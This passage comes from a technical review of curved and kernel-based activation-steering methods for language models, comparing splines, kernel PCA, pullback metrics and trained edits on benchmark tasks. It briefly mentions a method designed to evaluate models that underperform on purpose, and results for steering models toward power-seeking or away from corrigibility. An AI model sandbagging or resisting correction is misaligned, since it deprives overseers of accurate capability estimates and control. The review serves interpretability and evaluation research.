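This metric doesn't favour orderly transitions by itself either. If every output is allowed, the shortest route from 100% probability on "Monday" to 100% on "Thursday" mixes the two directly. That route is a quarter-turn on the sphere of outputs, while going through Tuesday and Wednesday takes three such turns. The orderly route is the shortest only because Wurgaft and colleagues restrict the outputs to the fitted behaviour curve. When they removed this restriction in the simulated-car experiment described below, the optimised path left the activation curve.

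*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval et al., 2026) learns a metric instead of fitting a spline. It trains an encoder to map activations into a space where straight-line distances match the Hellinger distances between outputs. The method needs a list of possible answers, but users don't have to label each prompt, order the answers, or choose between an open and a closed curve.

They tested it on the same four tasks. At the end of each path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as under the better of the straight-line and spline baselines. The energy was lower than the baselines' by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but higher for letters and ages. The energy measures distances between outputs, which the encoder also learns from, so it may favour this method. Still, the results suggest that the labelled spline is not always the best path.

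### Steering on a surface

A single curve cannot describe a concept with two independent dimensions. To test such a concept, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama a larger version of the word-grid task that Lubana and colleagues used, with a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid.

They fitted a surface through the centroids for the 25 squares with a thin-plate spline, which bends as little as possible while passing through every point. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the model's predictions vertically across the grid with little horizontal movement, and moving along the other did the reverse. Moving in straight lines again produced jumps. Distances along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the surface of outputs, while straight-line distances had a correlation of 0.90. For a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

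Here, unlike in the calendar tasks, the model must have built the map from the prompt, because the words have no grid-like relationship in ordinary text. The result also suggests that an editor can change two properties separately using coordinates on a surface. But the analyst supplied each square's row and column, the surface passes through every centroid, and the evidence for separate control consists of plots averaged over five prompts.

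### The car on the hill

The mountain-car experiment uses a truly continuous quantity, the position of a car in a valley. The car has to build up speed by rolling back and forth before it can climb out. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame from the previous frame and the car's action. They then fitted a curve to the 64-dimensional activations of its image encoder, using the car's true position as the label.

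The curve folds back on itself, and the positions at its two ends have similar activations. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the car from position −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. In the predicted pictures, the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while the straight path blurred it and then made it jump to its destination.

The pictures are good evidence, because the network's own decoder produced them. The numerical results are much weaker. Distances along the activation and behaviour curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the "behaviour" in this comparison is not the predicted picture. It is a list of probabilities for positions, which Wurgaft and colleagues calculated from the activation itself:

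p(position b) ∝ exp( −‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5 )

where *v* is the activation and μ_b is the point on the activation curve for position *b*. This resembles the formula in the opening example. The behaviour is therefore a function of how close the activation is to the fitted curve, so it's unsurprising that the two curves match.

The reverse test has the same problem. The optimised paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight lines, and were closer in all 30 cases. But the target probabilities encode an activation's distances from 128 points on the curve, which should be enough to determine its position in a 64-dimensional space. An optimiser that matches those probabilities therefore almost has to recover the curve. Running the test on the predicted pictures would be more informative.

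### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Another test of an edit is whether it changes one quantity and leaves another alone. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. Llama has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly show the mean and standard deviation it has inferred.

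Activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, lay on a smooth bent curve. Activations for different standard deviations, with the mean fixed at 500, lay on a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. The straight edit added a multiple of the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300. When the mean reached 500, the output was much wider. Steering along a spline through the centroids for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

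This side effect is real, and the target standard deviation of 100 comes from the data rather than from a fitted behaviour curve. But steering along a straight line between two means does not have to widen the output distribution. Averaging the probabilities of the two endpoint distributions would give a standard deviation of 224, whereas averaging the logits of two exactly normal distributions would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the target standard deviation of 100. The side effect therefore also depends on the exact logits and on how the rest of the network processes the edited activation.

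The spline again uses more information than the straight edit, because it passes through a centroid for a mean of 500. A straight edit towards that centroid would be a fairer comparison.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes. They trained one for each mean and found that the probe directions changed smoothly as the mean increased. Steering along these changing directions kept the output's spread fairly steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Adding one fixed probe direction increased the spread.

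In a separate experiment, the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 partway through the list. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model naturally produces wide distributions when the evidence changes. The straight edit may push the model towards this uncertain state rather than one it never reaches naturally, but nobody seems to have compared the activations in the two cases.

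### Two curves that do not add up

If the mean and the standard deviation each have a curve, it would be convenient if we could combine them by addition:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + [c(μ, 100) − c(500, 100)] + [c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)]

where c(μ, σ) is the centroid for mean μ and standard deviation σ. To steer to a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 50, an editor would make the change for each and add them together.

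Sarfati and colleagues tested this and found that the predicted centroids did not match the real ones. They suggest that the mean and spread of a distribution interact in the representation. This is a problem for methods that treat an activation as a sum of separate shapes, at least when the properties are as closely related as these two.

Steering along a full surface also requires more centroids. With ten values for each property, two separate curves need about 20 centroids, while a full surface needs 100. A third property would raise the surface's total to 1,000.

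An independent public replication found the same widening under straight steering and steadier results along the spline. It also confirmed that the two curves do not combine, with errors growing towards the corners of the grid. However, even with Sarfati and colleagues' published code, it could not match their accuracy in estimating the probe for one mean from the probes for others. That failure weakens the evidence for a smooth family of probes but not the main steering result.

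### What counts as natural

The energy measure treats an output as natural if it is close to the behaviour curve, which is fitted only to prompts with a single correct answer. Given a sentence saying that a meeting is on either Monday or Thursday, a network could naturally split its probability evenly between those days, but the measure would treat this output as a failure. As the blog post *Single Token Geometry 04* argues, the fitted curves are built from observed activations and outputs and do not define what produces them.

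A single curve can leave out part of the structure, as one of Wurgaft and colleagues' own experiments shows. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days to a given day, which made it less certain of the larger sums. The centroids then formed several circles, arranged roughly like a cylinder, with more and less certain answers on different circles. Steering around a circle still moved the answer through the days in order. A curve that averages over all the sums would miss the second dimension, certainty, and some natural outputs would lie off the curve.

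Wurgaft and colleagues call the energy a tractable proxy for distance from the model's natural outputs. They are more direct about several other limits:

- The possible answers are the concepts themselves, so the outputs directly show how the concept is organised. A behaviour such as flattery has no equivalent list of answer tokens.
- The experiments measure only the next token, not how the edit affects a longer response.
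- The analyst already knows how the values relate to one another, and needs this to define coordinates on the curve or surface.
- The edits change final answers, while the most useful kinds of control may require changing an intermediate step.

Sarfati and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their results cover only numbers.

The experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues are too narrow to support their suggestion that the known problems of linear steering come from ignoring curvature. None of them tests the behaviours on which linear steering usually fails. Goodfire also notes that linear steering works when a concept lies on a straight line.

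Even on these simple tasks, the benefit may come from knowing where the intermediate values are rather than from following a smooth curve between them. In the opening example, we could replace the arc with straight segments that run from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Halfway along this path, Tuesday and Wednesday together get about 99% of the probability, almost as much as on the arc. Neither research group compared its spline with straight segments through the same centroids, or left out a value to see whether the curve could still reach it.

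## Do curved interventions help with open-ended behaviour?

To fit a spline through the weekdays, researchers need a centroid for each day and the order of the days. For honesty, sycophancy or tone, they usually have only two groups of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the smoothest curve through two centroids is a straight line. Several methods from 2026 still make curved edits. Some use the spread of activations within each group, some use the network's response to small edits, and others train the edit on good and bad outputs.

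### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary PCA with kernel PCA. A kernel compares two vectors by taking the dot product of longer lists of numbers computed from each vector. For example, if *x* and *y* are two-dimensional, (x·y)² is the dot product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and (y₁², √2·y₁y₂, y₂²). Curveball steering uses the kernel (x·y + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and *p* is 2 or 3. Because the longer lists contain squares and products, a straight line in the space of these lists usually corresponds to a curve in the original activation space.

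The method has four steps:

1. Collect activations with and without the behaviour, and use kernel PCA to give each one a short list of coordinates.
2. Average the coordinates of each group, and take the direction from one average to the other.
3. At each generated token, convert the current activation to these coordinates and back again. The difference between the original and the result is the residual.
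4. Move a distance α in the chosen direction, convert the new coordinates back into an activation, and add the residual.

Without the residual, each edit would erase everything the few coordinates don't capture. The conversion back to an activation is approximate. It uses a weighted combination of training activations, with the weights depending on the kernel.

Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, against a difference-of-means vector. The first four rows of the table give the rise in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in percentage points. The last four give the rise in a language model's score for the tone of free-form answers, out of 100. ("Self-awareness" means recognising that it is an AI, and "corrigibility" means accepting correction or shutdown.)

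| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

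Curveball steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, some by a wide margin. On the free-form answers, which are the more relevant test, it won three, tied one and lost four. Its average gain in tone was 60 points, compared with 65 for the straight vector.

The linear baseline also looks suspiciously weak on Phi's multiple-choice questions. It moved each of the four behaviours by less than three points, although straight vectors raised the same model's tone scores by 61 to 90. The steering strengths tested on those questions may have been too low.

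The tone scores don't show whether the text stayed readable, so fluency needs its own score. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a study of how to tune linear steering on open-ended text, found that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour. For example, a judge might score nonsense as hallucination.

### Does the gain depend on curvature?

Raval and colleagues attribute their gains to curvature. To measure it, they trained variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short code and rebuild the activation from that code. For pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path under the decoder's pullback metric by the straight-line distance between the two codes. The ratios differed between behaviours, and many were well above 1.

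But the two distances have different units, since the first is measured in activation space and the second in the space of codes. A linear decoder that tripled every length would give a ratio of 3 everywhere, so the ratio alone can't show that the activations are curved.

The direct test of how the gain from Curveball steering varies with curvature used artificial data, with two groups of points on patches of a sphere. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, so a larger κ means a smaller, more curved sphere. Curveball and straight steering did about equally well when κ was below 2. Straight steering got much worse when κ was above about 8, and above 10 Curveball steering stayed about three times closer to the training points. Across all settings, Curveball steering got at least roughly as close to the target as straight steering in 73% of cases.

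This shows that the method can help on a curved surface, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. The steering strengths ran from 0 to 20 for every radius, so the same straight step overshoots a small sphere by much more than a large one. A fairer comparison would use each method's best strength at each curvature. For the language models, Raval and colleagues say that better performance correlates with higher curvature, but this claim relies on the ratio above and on only a few behaviours.

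### Attraction and repulsion

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, use a kernel without PCA. If the *a*'s are activations without the behaviour and the *b*'s are activations with it, they give every activation *x* the score

Π(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ)

and move *x* a fixed distance in the direction that raises the score fastest, usually in a single step. With the kernel k(x, y) = x·y, this direction is mean(*b*) − mean(*a*) for every *x*, so the method reduces to difference of means. The default kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. Every *b* then pulls *x* towards itself and every *a* pushes *x* away, with a force that depends on distance.

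Suppose the activations without the behaviour are at 0 on a line, and those with it are at −2 and 2. The two averages are equal, so the difference-of-means vector is zero and linear steering does nothing. With σ = 1, the kernel method moves an activation at 0.5 to the right and one at −0.5 to the left, each towards the nearer group. The method succeeds because its direction depends on the starting point, even though nothing in this example is curved.

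The edit may be closer to a straight one than the example suggests. Distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar, and Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance, so most pairs would have a similarity near exp(−½), or about 0.61. If every pair had exactly that similarity, the pushes and pulls would add up to a multiple of mean(*b*) − mean(*a*), which is the straight vector. The angle between this edit and the straight one would show how much the kernel changes the edit's direction.

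Of the methods tested, this one had the strongest effects on four multiple-choice behaviours from the CAA work. In a text-to-image model, it also induced styles better than Mean-AcT, an existing method, at most strengths, and the pictures still matched their prompts. The four behaviours were ones that responded to steering, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on behaviours that don't.

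### Measuring an edit by its effect on the output

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, try to limit side effects by avoiding the directions that change a model's predictions most, much as Azizi and colleagues did by removing sharp directions. They measure the size of an edit with a pullback metric *G*, based on the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) For a small edit δ, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀGδ. If *q* is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, the edit that achieves a given rise with the least change to the output is proportional to

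G⁻¹q

Suppose *G* has the entries 100 and 1 on its diagonal, *q* is (1, 1), and we want to raise the score by 1. The straight edit (0.5, 0.5) disturbs the output by 12.6. The edit (0.01, 0.99) raises the score by the same amount but disturbs the output by only 0.5, because it moves mostly along the direction that affects the output least.

FishBack takes many such steps and recalculates the direction after each one, so its path can bend. Wang and colleagues tested it on three changes to verbs, such as "run" to "runs". They compared methods at equal probabilities of the new form and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed (off-target KL divergence). The table gives the median ratio of the other method's divergence to FishBack's. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

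| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| The best of five steering methods for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative because the flat version also adapts to each input and recalculates its direction, so the difference must come from the metric itself. In the larger models, this advantage was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the network.

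However, the metric describes how the output responds to edits, not the shape of the concept, so FishBack could help even if the model represented every concept as a straight line. The comparison also includes only cases where both methods reached all four target probabilities. For the comparison with CAA, this left 142 of 300 cases in Llama and 223 of 600 in Qwen.

Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts could not change the conclusion, because a flat edit can never do better than a curved one under their approximation. This is true, but the approximation covers only the next token, and an edit that barely changes the next token could still change the rest of an answer. Verb endings are also very different from open-ended behaviour such as sycophancy, so results for one may not hold for the other.

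FishBack also has to compute a new edit for each prompt. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) averages the metric over reference prompts to get one update that works on new prompts. In 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the metric predicted the effect of very small edits almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.00 between measured and predicted divergence. Picozzi reports that, across steering and several other uses, the method reduced off-target change by a factor of up to about 100 compared with flat distances. The theory only guarantees an advantage for small edits.

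### Training the edit

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of a concept. It adds small trainable matrices to the four weight matrices in every attention block and trains them on pairs of better and worse responses for many concepts. The model receives the concept along with the user's instruction. This is a form of fine-tuning, but Jafari and colleagues call it steering because the same trained weights change the activations differently for each input.

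On AxBench, MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models tested, on concepts not in its training data. The combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency, which runs from 0 to 2, rose from 0.97 to 1.62 in Llama 3.2 3B but only from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3 4B. Fluency improved in every model, but instruction-following got worse in five of the six, falling from 1.77 to 1.47 in Gemma 2 2B. General knowledge and truthfulness showed no consistent decline. The training examples came from the same group as AxBench, which probably gave MetaSteer an advantage over prompting.

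This doesn't show that nonlinearity caused the gain, since a straight vector trained on the same pairs might also have done well. But Jafari and colleagues offer some evidence about which concepts are least linear. For 150 concepts, they compared MetaSteer's average effect on the activations with the CAA vector. The two matched best for broad changes such as language or output format, and less well for concepts such as argument framing. They acknowledge that a poor match could also mean that CAA found a poor straight direction.

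In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) build a steering vector from labelled answers. They designed the method for evaluating models that underperform on purpose, where no activations from honest attempts are available. For each of *k* multiple-choice questions, they set a target in which the correct answer's logit is 5 above the highest logit among the wrong answers. They then search for one vector that moves the outputs for all *k* questions towards their targets. The search follows a curve because it takes small steps and recalculates the effect of each direction as it goes, but the final edit acts along a single straight direction.

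A well-chosen straight direction, found with 40 labelled questions, raised average accuracy on new questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 5% to 85%. This was almost as good as LoRA fine-tuning, which reached 88% with about 3,000 times as many trained parameters. The successful version used only the five directions with the largest effects, and in 16 of 18 comparisons it beat the version that hit every target exactly. The straight direction was also nearly perpendicular to the difference-of-means vector from honest attempts, which is more evidence that very different vectors can produce similar behaviour.

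### Emotions on a circle

Emotions seem well suited to curved steering because psychologists often arrange them roughly in a circle, by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic they are). *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar circle among difference-of-means vectors for emotions. The two axes come from the model's ratings of 27 emotion words, while the vectors come from separate text passages, so the method doesn't force the vectors into a circle.

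Other evidence supports the layout. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) recovers it for 171 emotions in a Gemma model using ordinary PCA, without fitting to any ratings. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a layout much like human ratings in nearly all layers of Gemma 2 9B and all but the early layers of Mistral 7B.

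But the emotion circle gives little reason to steer along a curve. Its centre should correspond to neutral text, which models produce all the time, whereas the centre of the weekday circle is empty. A straight path from anger to joy through neutrality is therefore natural. Two straight vectors, one for valence and one for arousal, can also reach any point in the plane.

The plane also leaves out some distinctions. "Outraged" and "nervous" both fall in the unpleasant, energetic corner, so an edit towards that corner can't target one over the other. In related work, *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) trained text embeddings to arrange emotions in a circle. These were easier to interpret than conventional embeddings but worse at telling fine-grained emotions apart.

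Some graded traits follow curved paths in a model's activations. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fits a learned curve to each trait in text-to-image models. Over the full range, the nonlinear part accounted for 25% of the curve's variation for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. It accounted for less over shorter ranges, so curves may matter mainly for large edits. The learned curve also predicted changes in activations better than a straight line did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 instead of 0.37.

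### Adapting to the input without a curve

The kernel methods choose a new direction for each activation, while their linear baselines use one direction for all of them. Raval and colleagues' analysis suggests that this difference could explain much of the kernel methods' gain. When they divided Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters and computed a straight vector for each, these vectors differed considerably from the overall one. A natural baseline would be to steer each cluster with its own straight vector, without using a curve.

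Activation length is another possible explanation. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* separates a linear edit into a change of angle and a change of length, and argues that each needs its own setting. SphericalSteer, one of the methods evaluated in *Steering Geometry* (2026), rotates activations towards a fixed direction without changing their length. If a kernel method beats ordinary linear steering but not this kind of rotation, its advantage may come only from controlling length better.

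The methods also differ in what they need and what researchers compared them with:

| Method | Labelled data | Cost of an edit | Compared with prompting or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball steering | About 5,700–9,800 examples per behaviour | Kernel calculations at every token | Neither |
| Kernelized Activation Steering | Two sets of examples, or one pair in a further test | Comparison with every stored example | Mainly compared with other steering methods |
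| FishBack | Word pairs that define the concept | A few hundred partial forward passes per prompt in the 8B models | ReFT, which trains its edits, but not prompting |
| MetaSteer | A large collection of response pairs | Small after training | Prompting |
| Activation Flow | 40 questions in the main result | Small after the vector is found | LoRA fine-tuning |

Prompting is the obvious alternative for changing tone or personality. Of these methods, only MetaSteer clearly beats prompting on open-ended text, and it doesn't model geometry.

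### What reliable control would require

A deployed model may write several pages, and an edit has to keep working throughout. Curveball steering edits every new token, and each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors could accumulate. The FishBack and Activation Flow tests cover only the next token. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of where to intervene when a behaviour is spread across a long response.

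MetaSteer has the most evidence on longer interactions, but the results are mixed. Jafari and colleagues steered models towards emotions in games about dividing money, and checked whether each emotion shifted the model's choices in the same direction as it shifts people's. MetaSteer scored 15 to 22 out of 30, and beat an earlier method in five of six models. But guessing the direction at random would score about 15 on average, so only the two best scores are clearly encouraging. In long answers meant to express a personality trait, MetaSteer and prompting differed by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale.

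Users may also want to combine edits, for example to make a model both more honest and warmer in tone. Straight vectors can be added in any order, though their effects may interfere. With curved edits, the order may matter, because the first edit can move the activation to a place where the second has a different direction. The Curveball and FishBack experiments steer one property at a time. Sarfati and colleagues failed to combine the curves for mean and standard deviation, which suggests that combining curved edits may be difficult.

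A steering method can work well on average and still fail on some new inputs, as Braun's results for linear steering showed. Curveball steering could likewise backfire on many inputs despite its average gains, and its training and test questions came from the same automated process. Tan, Le and Williams-King describe one of Picozzi's tests, in which an update computed from four prompts was applied to eight new ones, too few to find rare failures. MetaSteer was tested much more broadly, on new concepts and outside benchmarks.

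The largest model in these language experiments has about 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the most capable deployed models have. The advantage of FishBack's metric was larger in the 8B models than in GPT-2, which gives some reason for optimism. But MetaSteer's lead over prompting on AxBench shrank with model size in all three families, from 0.65 to 0.23 in Llama, 0.46 to 0.28 in Gemma and 0.22 to 0.06 in Qwen. The larger models responded better to prompts, while MetaSteer's own scores hardly changed. If this continues, prompting would overtake MetaSteer in models not much larger than these.
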